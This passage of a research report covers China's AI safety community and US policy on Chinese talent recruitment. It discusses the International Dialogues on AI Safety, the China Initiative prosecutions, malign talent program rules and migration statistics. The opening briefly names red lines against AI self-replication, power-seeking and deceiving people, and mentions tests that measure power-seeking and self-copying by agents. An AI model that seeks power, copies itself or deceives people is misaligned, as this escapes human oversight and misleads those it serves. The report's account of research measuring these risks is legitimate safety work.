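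The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more senior people. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua dean and former president of Baidu, started them in October 2023. Participants had met five times by April 2026, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines: AI should not replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, assist weapons development, carry out cyberattacks or deceive people.

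It is hard to show that these meetings changed what laboratories study. Tianjin's test for power-seeking was available by May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, so its designers had probably begun before the statement. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reported that Chinese researchers later measured the risk that AI agents would copy themselves. That risk matches one of the red lines, but the researchers could equally have taken the question from published research.

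The dialogues have a clearer link to a proposal about funding. The first two meetings called for governments and companies to devote at least a third of their AI research money to safety and governance. Concordia AI found that the idea of a minimum share had been almost absent from Chinese debate before then. By May 2024, Zhang Ya-Qin, the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, all supported minimums of 10% to 20% for companies. Zhang Ya-Qin had a direct connection to the dialogues, having helped found them.

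Zhipu AI's chief executive signed a statement from the dialogues, and in May 2024 the company joined an international set of safety commitments in Seoul. But none of the Chinese companies that made those commitments had fulfilled them when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The article describes compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

Some participants in the dialogues also have influence in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its leading figures include Yao, the former diplomat Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan. Fu and Xue have signed statements from the dialogues. Of the three, only Yao is a computer scientist, so people who have never run an AI laboratory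 can also help bring safety ideas into Chinese policy.

### Is publication enough?

The main argument for publication is speed. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that for most of the previous five years, it was unclear whether Chinese scientists shared Western fears of extreme risks from AI. Within two years, research papers, public statements and government documents offered growing evidence that they did. Recruitment programs work too slowly to produce such a change. Yang's group also built BeaverTails using questions and a model released in the United States.

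Ash and colleagues found gains among researchers who gained a Young Thousand Talents winner as a colleague, which suggests that newcomers pass on knowledge that isn't in papers. But the finding covers science in general, and AI researchers publish code and models, which may make such personal teaching less necessary.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was rare among Chinese safety papers in early 2024, although Western researchers had published on it for years. This could mean that published papers were not enough to spread the research to China. Concordia AI offers a simpler explanation, that much interpretability research uses models too small for its database. Both the number and the share of interpretability papers rose during 2024. Checking whether the new authors had worked abroad or with foreign co-authors would help separate the two explanations.

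Chinese AI safety may now be shorter of jobs than of ideas. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*, talented graduates in Beijing want to work on safety full-time but find little beyond underfunded doctorates and a handful of posts. Independent organizations have almost no money, partly because Chinese law makes foreign donations difficult. State-backed institutions do most of the safety work, and Shanghai AI Lab alone accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database.

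A returnee with a startup package can therefore offer paid places to students who already know the literature, which a published paper cannot provide. But this advantage comes from the university post rather than from time abroad. Huang and Dong can supervise safety students too, so a university that wants more safety research could hire a home-trained professor and give them the same number of doctoral places.

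## US prosecutions and disclosure rules on talent programs

US concern about talent programs centres on scientists who hold both a Chinese post and a US research grant. An undisclosed second employer can make demands on a scientist's time and loyalty. Two governments may pay for the same experiment, and unpublished results may reach China before their owner agrees to share them.

### The Senate investigation of 2019

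In November 2019 a Senate investigations subcommittee led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Tom Carper published *Threats to the U.S. Research Enterprise*. Its staff collected talent program contracts and incidents known to federal agencies. In one incident, a Thousand Talents member at an Energy Department laboratory took about 30,000 files before leaving for China. Other members set up "shadow labs" in China that repeated their American work. The subcommittee also criticised the FBI and the funding agencies for responding slowly and lacking common disclosure rules.

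The contracts are good evidence of what some Chinese institutions asked for. The incidents are weaker evidence of how members usually behaved, because agencies notice the cases that go wrong. The Thousand Talents Plan had 7,000 to 8,000 members by 2018, according to the National Academies, and a handful of cases cannot show what share of them misled anyone.

The civil rights group Advancing Justice | AAJC wrote its *Testimony on “Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China’s Talent Recruitment Plans”* (2019) for the subcommittee's hearing. It accepted that the Chinese government engages in economic espionage in some instances, but warned of surveillance, profiling and false prosecutions by the FBI.

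### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the Justice Department's China Initiative in November 2018, mainly to prosecute trade secret theft. The department ended it in February 2022.

The Justice Department never defined which cases belonged to the China Initiative, so the best-known count comes from reporters at MIT Technology Review. By December 2021 they had found 77 cases against 148 people. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the law against stealing trade secrets. A growing share concerned academics accused of leaving Chinese posts or grants off US forms.

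Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then. The rest included some who were still awaiting trial and others who were outside the United States, where prosecutors could not reach them. But the cases against academics often went badly for the government. In September 2021, for example, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, after a jury had failed to reach a verdict.

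### Charles Lieber and Gang Chen

Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, was the most prominent academic convicted under the initiative. Prosecutors said his Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology offered up to $50,000 a month, more than ten times the plan's usual part-time payment, plus living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. In return, he was to train young staff, apply for patents and publish in the university's name. During the same years, he led research that received millions of dollars from the Defense Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

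Defense Department investigators asked Harvard chemist Charles Lieber about the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, and NIH asked Harvard about his Chinese ties. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements to both agencies, filing false tax returns and failing to report a Chinese bank account. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage or giving away secrets. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of home confinement and a $50,000 fine.

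Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), before trial. Agents had arrested him in January 2021. Prosecutors alleged that he had hidden positions with Chinese institutions when he applied for an Energy Department grant in 2017, and also charged him over a foreign bank account and a tax return. They pointed to millions of dollars from SUSTech, a university in Shenzhen. MIT replied that the money was for a collaboration between SUSTech and MIT, not for Chen.

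A year later, prosecutors told the court that they could no longer prove the charges and dropped them all. Energy Department officials had reportedly told the prosecutors that the application form did not require Chen to list the posts.

Both cases depended on what the government had asked. Lieber gave false answers to direct questions, while Chen filled in a form whose requirements the government itself had misread. Clearer rules would therefore have protected honest applicants and also made it easier to convict anyone who lied.

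### The charge of ethnic profiling

MIT Technology Review counted 148 defendants, of whom 130 (88%) were of Chinese heritage. Critics took the figure as a sign that investigators were choosing suspects by ethnicity.

The figure alone does not show whether enforcement was biased. According to the National Academies, China's talent programs mainly courted Chinese nationals and people of Chinese descent, so even impartial enforcement would have produced a high share of them among defendants. A fair test would compare how often researchers with and without Chinese names were investigated for the same omission. The government has never published the data for such a test, and court records do not include people who were never investigated.

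Matthew Olsen, the Justice Department official who ended the initiative, said he believed his colleagues had acted out of genuine concern for national security. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard. He said the department would continue to bring such cases but would give more weight to whether the person had meant to deceive and whether national security was at stake. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to set up a similar program, but the bill did not become law.

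### What makes a program "malign"

The current rules come from the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, in which Congress told research agencies to stop funding people who belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". An arrangement is malign only if it meets all three parts of the definition in Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

The researcher must receive compensation from a foreign government at any level, or from an entity that is based in, funded by or affiliated with a foreign country. Compensation includes cash, research funding, free travel, honorific titles, career opportunities and promises of future pay.

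The program must also be sponsored by an entity based in China, North Korea, Russia or Iran, or by an institution or program on one of two Defense Department lists kept under section 1286 of a 2018 defence law. Any program sponsored by a Chinese university therefore meets this part of the test.

That leaves the conditions attached to the compensation, which usually decide a Chinese case. One of these nine is enough:

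| | Condition in the law | Bearing on an Overseas Fund offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transferring US-owned or federally funded nonpublic information without authorisation | None, unless the host asks for such material |
| 2 | Having to recruit trainees or researchers into the program, position or activity | Unclear for a professor who must take students |
| 3 | Setting up a laboratory or taking a foreign post in breach of a federal award's terms | Only if the researcher still has a federal award |
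| 4 | Being unable to end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances | Depends on the penalty for leaving within three years |
| 5 | Being limited in carrying out a federal award, or having to do work that substantially overlaps with one | Only if the researcher still has a federal award |
| 6 | Having to apply for, and win, money from the foreign government's funding agencies, with the foreign organisation as recipient | Close to how the fund works |
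| 7 | Having to leave a US institution or funder out of acknowledgements, against the rules | Only if the work has federal funding |
| 8 | Having to hide participation from a US funder or employer | Only if the host demands secrecy |
| 9 | Having a conflict of interest or commitment that breaks a federal award's terms | Only if the researcher still has a federal award |

The sixth condition is the hardest to apply, because Overseas Fund grants come from a state agency and go through the host institution. A contract would probably meet the condition if it required the researcher to win an Overseas Fund award, but probably not if it only allowed an application. Many offers fall between these two cases, because the university promises a better package if the application succeeds.

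The definition also covers a "position", so even an ordinary professorship outside any talent program could count as malign if its contract makes an NSFC grant a firm requirement.

The "malign" label does not affect someone who neither holds nor seeks US federal research money. The law makes members of a malign program ineligible for awards, but it does not make membership a crime.

Under the U.S. Code, agencies may not use their talent program policies to forbid open publication, conference talks, open and reciprocal research exchanges, or advising a foreign student. This protection does not apply if the activity is funded, organised or managed by an institution or program on the section 1286 lists. The law also requires agencies not to target or stigmatise people for their race, ethnicity or national origin.

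### How the National Science Foundation applies the ban

NSF, which is unrelated to China's NSFC, applies the ban to "senior/key personnel", the people who lead a project or contribute substantially to it. Under NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), anyone who is currently party to a malign program cannot serve in such a role on a proposal, or on any award made after 20 May 2024.

When a university submits a proposal, each senior person certifies that they are not a party to a malign program, and the university certifies that they have all done so. After that, the project's leader (the principal investigator) and any co-leaders must certify every year. NSF plans to extend the annual certification to all senior personnel.

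Researchers must declare foreign talent programs even if they are not malign. The White House science office defined this wider category in guidelines issued on 14 February 2024, which the University of California's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* reproduces. The definition includes almost any program, position or activity for which a foreign government or institution provides compensation. The University of Arkansas' *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* lists exceptions for sabbaticals and visiting posts that do not conflict with the funding agency's interests, and for honours such as the Nobel Prize.

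Stony Brook University's *National Science Foundation (NSF) Research Security Guidance* explains that participation in the wider category of foreign talent programs is not necessarily forbidden, but researchers may have to disclose the appointment, pay and obligations that come with it. According to Brown University, senior personnel on NSF projects must also report support that a foreign talent program funds through an intermediary, even if they do not belong to the program.

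Since 2 December 2025, NSF has also required universities to keep copies of foreign contracts and provide them on request. If a contract interferes with the funded work or duplicates it, an agency can have the researcher replaced, cut the budget, or suspend or end the award. The agency must prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning they are more likely true than not. It must also, as far as practicable, give the researcher a chance to reply and appeal. An agency can therefore end an award on evidence that falls short of the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a criminal conviction.

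Researchers who lie on disclosure forms can still end up in court. Florida State University's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Program Certification* (2026), a form for NIH awards, warns signatories that a misstatement or omission may lead to prosecution and civil liability. If Chen's application had included such a certification, the two sides would have had clearer wording to argue over, though they might still have disagreed about what it covered.

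### From talent contracts to whole universities

Other agencies have followed NSF. Since 9 August 2024, the Defense Department has been unable to fund projects that have a senior team member in a malign foreign talent program, according to the University of Montana's *Introduction to Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs and Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs*. Annual certification began at the Department of Agriculture on 7 August 2025, and certification with NIH proposals began on 25 January 2026, according to the University of Oregon's *Foreign Talent Programs*.

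The newer measures apply based on the Chinese institution involved, whatever the researcher's contract says. On 8 July 2026, NSF published a letter, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*, announcing a policy based on 12 US government lists. According to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*, the policy would bar senior personnel from working with a listed institution or its employees on NSF-funded research. They also could not hold a post at such an institution or accept research support from it during the award. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, describes this as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

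The NSF policy would affect returnees who still collaborate with their old laboratories. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* warns that the policy covers former students and postdocs who join a listed institution. Suppose a professor at a listed Chinese university wants to finish a robustness paper with a former American supervisor. If the policy is in force and an NSF award funds the supervisor's share, the collaboration would have to stop, even if the professor has no talent award and moved years ago.

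NSF planned to begin the policy on 1 October 2026, but there is no clear public sign that it did. The policy was still forthcoming when the University of Kentucky sent its researchers a reminder some time after 4 August.

The Defense Department has already acted on its section 1286 list of foreign institutions. By October 2026 the list contained 130 organisations, most of them Chinese, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). In August the department had ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal funding, and the audits led to more than 80 termination-related actions. Virginia Tech, for example, moved up the end of a joint undergraduate program with Xidian University, in which it had planned to let enrolled students continue until 2029.

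Tsinghua, which employs Tianxing He and Kaifeng Lyu, may be added to the list next. In October, John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the department asking it to add 58 Chinese universities and colleges, including Tsinghua, and 62 laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools*. His letter does not itself change the list. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 23 October by accusing the United States of forcing research institutions to take sides, according to The Straits Times' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*.

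Members of both houses of Congress have proposed to extend such a ban to every agency. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* would stop anyone from using a federal research award to collaborate with a listed institution. The bill appears not to have advanced since its introduction, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
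|---|---|
| Ban on members of malign programs | In force at NSF and the Defense Department |
| Duty to keep foreign contracts for NSF | In force since December 2025 |
| Certification with NIH proposals | In force since January 2026 |
| NSF ban on work with listed institutions | Announced; start planned for October 2026 but unconfirmed |
| Adding Tsinghua and 57 others to the section 1286 list | Requested in October 2026; no decision known |
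| Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act | Introduced; not known to have passed |

Visa rules do not depend on whether someone has a talent award. A May 2020 presidential proclamation kept out Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, though President Trump later said Chinese students were welcome. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B visa, which American universities use to hire foreign researchers. The fee was set to last a year unless he extended it.

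### A researcher who resigns and moves

Suppose a machine learning researcher named Lin co-leads an NSF project in California. She wins an Overseas Fund award, resigns, as the fund requires, and starts full-time at a university in Hangzhou on 1 January 2027. Before she leaves, NSF approves a colleague to take over her part of the project.

From January the ban does not apply to her, because she no longer has a role on a US award. Her contract may well meet the sixth condition, since the deal includes an NSFC grant paid to her new employer. But she does not have to certify anything to NSF, and she has not broken the law by accepting Chinese money.

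The months before she leaves are riskier. If she signed the Hangzhou contract in May and stayed in a senior role on the NSF project until December, she was a party to the contract for seven months while in that role. She had to disclose the contract during that time, and if it met one of the nine conditions, she was not eligible to remain on the project. Resigning later does not correct a false certification she signed in June.

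Lin can take her skills and anything already public. She needs the California university's permission to copy unpublished data or code that belongs to it, whether or not she has a talent award. If she keeps a senior role on the NSF project after the move, perhaps to help a student finish, her Chinese post would be a current foreign appointment, and the project could lose its funding.

If she returned to America in 2032, after her award had ended, the ban on current parties would not by itself prevent her from applying to NSF.

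### A researcher who signs while on a federal grant

Suppose Zhou, also invented, is an assistant professor in Texas. He leads an NSF project that began in 2025 and pays part of his salary. In April 2026 he signs a letter of intent with a university in Shanghai so it can enter him for the Overseas Fund. He will move only if he wins, and so far he has received nothing from China.

Being unpaid does not help him much, because promised future compensation counts and any Chinese university is a sponsor of concern. Whether the arrangement is malign therefore depends on the wording of the letter. A letter that only records a shared interest in a future job may meet none of the nine conditions. One that requires him to apply to NSFC through the university comes close to meeting the sixth, and one that forbids him to tell his Texas employer about the arrangement meets the eighth. If he starts supervising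 students in Shanghai before he resigns, he may also breach the terms of his NSF award.

Zhou should disclose the letter in any case. The U.S. Code's disclosure duty covers a talent program "contract, agreement, or other arrangement", which is broad enough to include a letter of intent. Disclosure has a real drawback, since his department will learn that he may leave while he is still waiting to hear whether he has won. But if he conceals the letter and then certifies that he has no malign tie, his position may be closer to Lieber's than to Chen's.

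If Zhou were instead a postdoc paid from his supervisor's grant, NSF would not normally count him as senior personnel and its certification would not apply to him, though his university might have its own disclosure rules. Many Overseas Fund applicants are postdocs, so the federal ban may miss a large share of the people the fund recruits.

Several points would remain uncertain even with the letter. The law does not specify whether someone becomes a "party" to a program by signing a non-binding letter or only by accepting the award. Nobody can promise to win a competitive grant, so it is unclear when a person is "required" to "successfully receive" one. The fund's three-year commitment might count as a contract that Zhou cannot end, but it might not if he could leave by repaying the money. Stony Brook advises researchers to ask its research security office before they accept such an offer.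 For Zhou, that means asking in April, because NSF's ban applies as soon as he becomes a party to a malign program, regardless of when his next annual certification is due.

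## How US scrutiny changed recruitment

The number of scientists with Chinese surnames who left the United States for China each year rose by about 40% between 2018, when the China Initiative began, and 2021. Departures had been rising long before 2018, however, and most AI researchers from China stayed in the United States. US scrutiny probably made Chinese offers more attractive to some scientists, but its effect is hard to separate from those of the pandemic, visa problems and better laboratories in China.

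### Did departures speed up after 2018?

The best-known count of scientists with Chinese surnames leaving the US comes from *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers searched a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with common Chinese surnames whose first paper gave a US address. They counted scientists as having left when their later papers gave a foreign address and no US one. According to Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Reverse Brain Drain?*, 900 of these scientists left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. The share who went to China rose from 48% to 67%.

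SCCEI reports that departures rose 75% after the China Initiative and concludes that the initiative accelerated them. The yearly figures are less clear. In a preprint with the same title, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) give the number of moves to China by field. The table below compares the 2021 figures with two simple projections based on growth from 2010 to 2018.

| Moves from the US to China | 2010 | 2018 | 2021 | 2021 if the same number had been added each year | 2021 at the same percentage growth |
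|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computer science | 77 | 196 | 298 | about 240 | about 280 |
| All fields | 370 | 1,062 | 1,490 | about 1,320 | about 1,580 |

Across all fields, the number of departures in 2021 was between the two projections, so whether departures accelerated depends on what kind of growth one expects. In engineering and computer science, which includes AI, departures exceeded both projections, but exceeded the higher one by only about 20 people.

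The timing also makes the increase harder to interpret, because more than half of the rise in engineering and computer science after 2018 came in 2021 alone, during the pandemic. The database ends that December, so a scientist who used only a Chinese address in 2021 and an American one again in 2022 would count as having left. The 2021 figure may therefore be too high. On the other hand, the method misses returnees who had published in China before they went abroad, because their first paper does not have a US address.

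Government surveys avoid these problems by estimating how many foreign graduates still live in the United States. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), published by NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports an 83% stay rate for Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019. NCSES had earlier reported a five-year stay rate of 88% for those who graduated between 2015 and 2017.

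The five-point drop from 88% may not be an effect of scrutiny. The National Science Board's *Five-year stay rates of foreign students on temporary visas receiving S&E doctorates* (2019) gives a Chinese rate of 95% in 2005, 85% in 2011 and 83% in 2017, so most of the long decline came before the China Initiative. The 88% may be unusually high, perhaps because pandemic travel restrictions kept some graduates from leaving. The survey methods have also changed, so a difference of a few points means little.

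NCSES's *Postgraduation plans of U.S. S&E doctorates on temporary resident visas* (2026) reports that 78.7% of Chinese graduates from 2020 to 2023 planned to stay in the United States, down from 81.8% of those from 2016 to 2019. The share rose slightly among Indian graduates and among foreign graduates as a whole, so the decline did not reflect a general loss of interest in staying.

The share of Chinese graduates with a firm American job or postdoc rose from 54% to 60%. The whole decline in the share planning to stay came from people who hoped to stay but had nothing arranged. Because more Chinese students graduated, the number who planned to stay still grew, from about 17,800 to 18,400. The number without such plans, which includes people who did not answer, grew faster, from about 4,000 to 5,000. Chinese universities can therefore have more candidates to recruit even while more Chinese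 graduates stay in America.

### Most AI researchers stayed

The best evidence on AI is a small follow-up study, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). It started from a sample of 675 authors at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and followed the 100 who had earned their first degree in China and were at US institutions that year. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were in other countries.

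Five of the ten had become professors at leading Chinese universities, two had founded companies, and two held senior jobs at large technology firms. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang do not say what the five professors study, so it is unclear from the sample whether any of them works on AI safety.

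With only 100 people, the 10% who moved to China is a rough estimate. The usual 95% interval is

*0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.10 ± 0.06*

or about 4% to 16%. For the five professors, a formula better suited to small numbers gives 2% to 11%. These ranges allow only for chance in who ended up in the sample.

The Carnegie result and the rise in departures can both be true. If 1% of a group of researchers leaves each year, 94% remain after six years. If the rate is 75% higher, at 1.75% a year, 90% remain. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish these cases reliably, because six and ten departures both fall well within the interval.

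Xie and colleagues similarly describe the number of returnees in science as a whole as very small compared with the number of Chinese-American scientists and engineers. In the conference data that Groenewegen-Lau and Hmaidi used, the share of AI researchers who went to China after an American doctorate also stayed below one in ten, although it doubled in three years.

The sample is a poor guide to people finishing doctorates now. Its members had already chosen America by 2019 and had a paper accepted at a very selective conference. Of the 87 who stayed, 40 are now professors and 41 work for companies, so most had a good job to give up by the time Chinese laboratories caught up. Someone graduating in 2027 will compare first jobs in the two countries, under different visa rules and with much stronger Chinese employers to choose from. The sample also leaves out everyone who had returned to China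 before the 2019 conference.

### How fear affects a scientist's choices

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States, though not necessarily for China. Junior faculty were more likely than senior faculty to have considered leaving.

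Among respondents who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of this group feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, a reasonable worry after the Gang Chen case. Engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want to avoid federal money.

A professor who gives up federal grants may become easier for a Chinese university to recruit, because the ban on federal grants to members of malign talent programs no longer deters them. They may also have trouble paying students, which makes a startup package more attractive. Unlike many other scientists, AI researchers can instead take industry funding or join a company.

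The survey probably exaggerates the fear, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group founded in response to Chen's arrest, distributed it through its members and 11 professional associations. People who felt that the China Initiative had harmed them had more reason to respond. Many people who think about leaving also never do, and 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

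Among respondents, 67% chose government investigations of Chinese-origin researchers as a reason for feeling unsafe, and 65% chose anti-Asian hate and violence. Clearer disclosure rules might ease the fear of investigations, but they would not reduce the fear of hate and violence.

The evidence that scrutiny damaged research is stronger. In 2018, NIH began asking universities about scientists with undisclosed foreign support, mostly from China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists who had coauthored papers with colleagues in China to 78,086 whose foreign coauthors were all in other countries.

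Both groups' later papers had fewer citations, partly because new papers have had less time to collect them. But citations fell about 10% further among scientists with Chinese co-authors, after adjustment for earlier productivity and other differences, while the number of papers in the main medical database fell by only about 2%. The citation gap began in 2019, before the pandemic. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them.

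One study found tentative signs that scientists with Chinese co-authors had become more likely to leave the United States, but few people moved. Fewer than a third of the scientists with Chinese co-authors had Asian surnames, so the estimate mostly describes people with Chinese colleagues rather than people from China. It also covers the life sciences, where researchers depend heavily on NIH funding, so it may not apply to AI.

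Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, whose accounts help explain the damage. Two had lost NIH funding for several years, and one of them nearly had to close the laboratory. Others felt they had to choose between American grants and Chinese collaborators, because any reporting mistake might lead to an investigation. Several changed their research topics.

Such pressure may also keep scientists from moving to China. None of these studies counts people who turned down a Chinese offer to protect a US grant, so they cannot show how much recruitment the scrutiny prevented.

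Individual moves are also easy to misread. Xie and colleagues mention Song-Chun Zhu in their discussion of departures under the China Initiative, and cite a pseudonymous article, popular on Chinese social media, that thanked Donald Trump for sending scientists like Zhu home. The article shows how some people in China saw the move, but it is not Zhu's own explanation.

### Students who chose other countries

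Scrutiny may also change how many people train in the United States. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs from the ORCID register to follow 129,223 people who began science and engineering doctorates between 2008 and 2019. It compared students whose names suggested they were ethnically Chinese with everyone else.

Enrolment trends for ethnically Chinese students and other students were similar until 2016. After that, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student would enrol in a US doctoral program fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. This was a drop of about 15%, since 24% of the whole sample studied in the US. The drop was larger, at 5.7 points, among Chinese students from the highest-ranked universities. Flynn and colleagues found that enrolment increased in other English-speaking countries but found no increase in China.

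Ethnically Chinese graduates of American universities also became less likely to take their first job in the United States, with the chance falling by 3.6 percentage points, or 4%. Jobs in Britain and other English-speaking countries account for at most 1.2 points of this, so about two thirds of the decline must have come from graduates going elsewhere. The main results include no separate estimate for jobs in China, though it is the obvious destination.

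The fall in enrolment began two years before the China Initiative, so the initiative cannot fully explain it. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China also became less likely to enrol, and the fall was larger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students were responding more to perceived hostility than to any formal rule. If so, ending the China Initiative in 2022 may have done little to win them back. However, the data end in 2019, and the working paper has not been peer-reviewed.

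In the same study, ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States also became 10% more likely than comparable colleagues to stop publishing. Some who stopped may have gone to China, but the figure is not evidence of return. It would include an AI researcher who joined an American company and stopped writing papers, and would leave out anyone who returned to China and kept publishing.

The shift to other countries does not necessarily reduce the number of returnees. A student who chooses London or Toronto over California can still return to China through the Overseas Fund. Yaodong Yang, for example, was in Britain before he joined Peking University. Studies that follow only people who leave the United States leave out such careers.

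### Other reasons to go home

The pandemic made moving to China harder, though long separation from relatives may have persuaded some people to go home. In February 2020 the United States barred foreigners who had recently been in China, and China restricted arrivals the following month. In late 2025, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, there were still less than 30% as many daily flights between the two countries as before the pandemic. One respondent to Xie and colleagues' survey, a US citizen who had quit his academic job over what he called an anti-Chinese atmosphere, wrote that his family would already have left if the pandemic had not cut off travel. Some departures after 2021 may therefore have been postponed moves.

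Immigration delays can push people out of the United States even when no one suspects them of wrongdoing. The country limits how many employment-based green cards, which give permanent residence, go to people from each country. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that each year of delay in one green card category was associated with a stay rate 2.4 percentage points lower for Chinese graduates, relative to graduates from the rest of the world. At that rate, a delay of slightly over two years would match the drop from 88% to 83%. This is an association, but it shows that investigations are not needed to explain a drop of that size.

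Industry pay probably keeps many AI researchers in America. More than half of the 41 company employees in the Carnegie sample work for seven of the largest US technology firms. A chemist who loses a federal grant has fewer such options, which may be one reason departures look more dramatic across science than in AI. Chinese companies compete for the same people, and at least four of the ten who moved to China went into business.

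Stay rates have been falling for a long time, which makes better Chinese laboratories a strong competing explanation. The rates fell most between 2007 and 2011, when China was starting the Thousand Talents Plan and spending more on research. Sheehan and Zhuang note that, as recently as five or ten years ago, there were few places in China to do leading AI research. Researchers can now return and still do leading work.

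Family reasons are the hardest to measure. Publication records show that a researcher moved from Boston to Beijing, but not whether a parent had fallen ill or a spouse had found a job there. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the reasons for returning as varied and often personal, and none of these studies estimates how much family matters.

Most of the evidence also predates the American research cuts and visa changes of 2025 and 2026. Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019, Xie and colleagues' and Jia and colleagues' in 2021, and the stay-rate data in early 2023. Only the Carnegie follow-up reaches late 2025, and it does not give the dates of the ten moves. The survey by Azoulay and colleagues is also recent, but it measures intentions rather than moves.

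If more AI researchers return in these years, the research cuts could be the reason even if security rules played no part. A postdoc whose laboratory loses its grant needs a new job, and NSFC held an extra recruitment round in 2025. A useful study would compare Chinese and Indian AI researchers in the same American departments, because the cuts should affect both groups while scrutiny of ties to China should mainly affect the Chinese researchers. The study would still have to account for the appeal of laboratories in China.

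### Researchers who never leave China

The larger change in AI may be that fewer talented people leave China at all. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, researchers with first degrees from China made up 29% of authors in the 2019 NeurIPS sample and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%, while the US share fell from 59% to 42%.

By a rough estimate, at least 56% of Chinese-origin authors worked in China in 2022, up from 37% in 2019. The 2022 study does not report this share, so the estimate assumes that everyone at a Chinese institution came from China, which gives at least 28 / 50. For 2019, the same assumption gives 11 / 29, or 38%, close to the actual 37%. Some of these people had returned from abroad, but returnees alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in three years.

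Chinese AI departments that once had to look abroad for researchers with papers at the leading conferences can now find many of them in China. These researchers do not need help with an international move, but they do not qualify for the Overseas Fund, so universities must pay for the hires with their own money or smaller domestic grants.

Flynn and colleagues found no increase in the share of ethnically Chinese students who enrolled in Chinese doctoral programs up to 2019. If more AI students are staying in China, the change either came later or is stronger in AI than in science as a whole. Their data exclude students who started doctorates in 2020 or later, many of whom are only now applying for faculty jobs.
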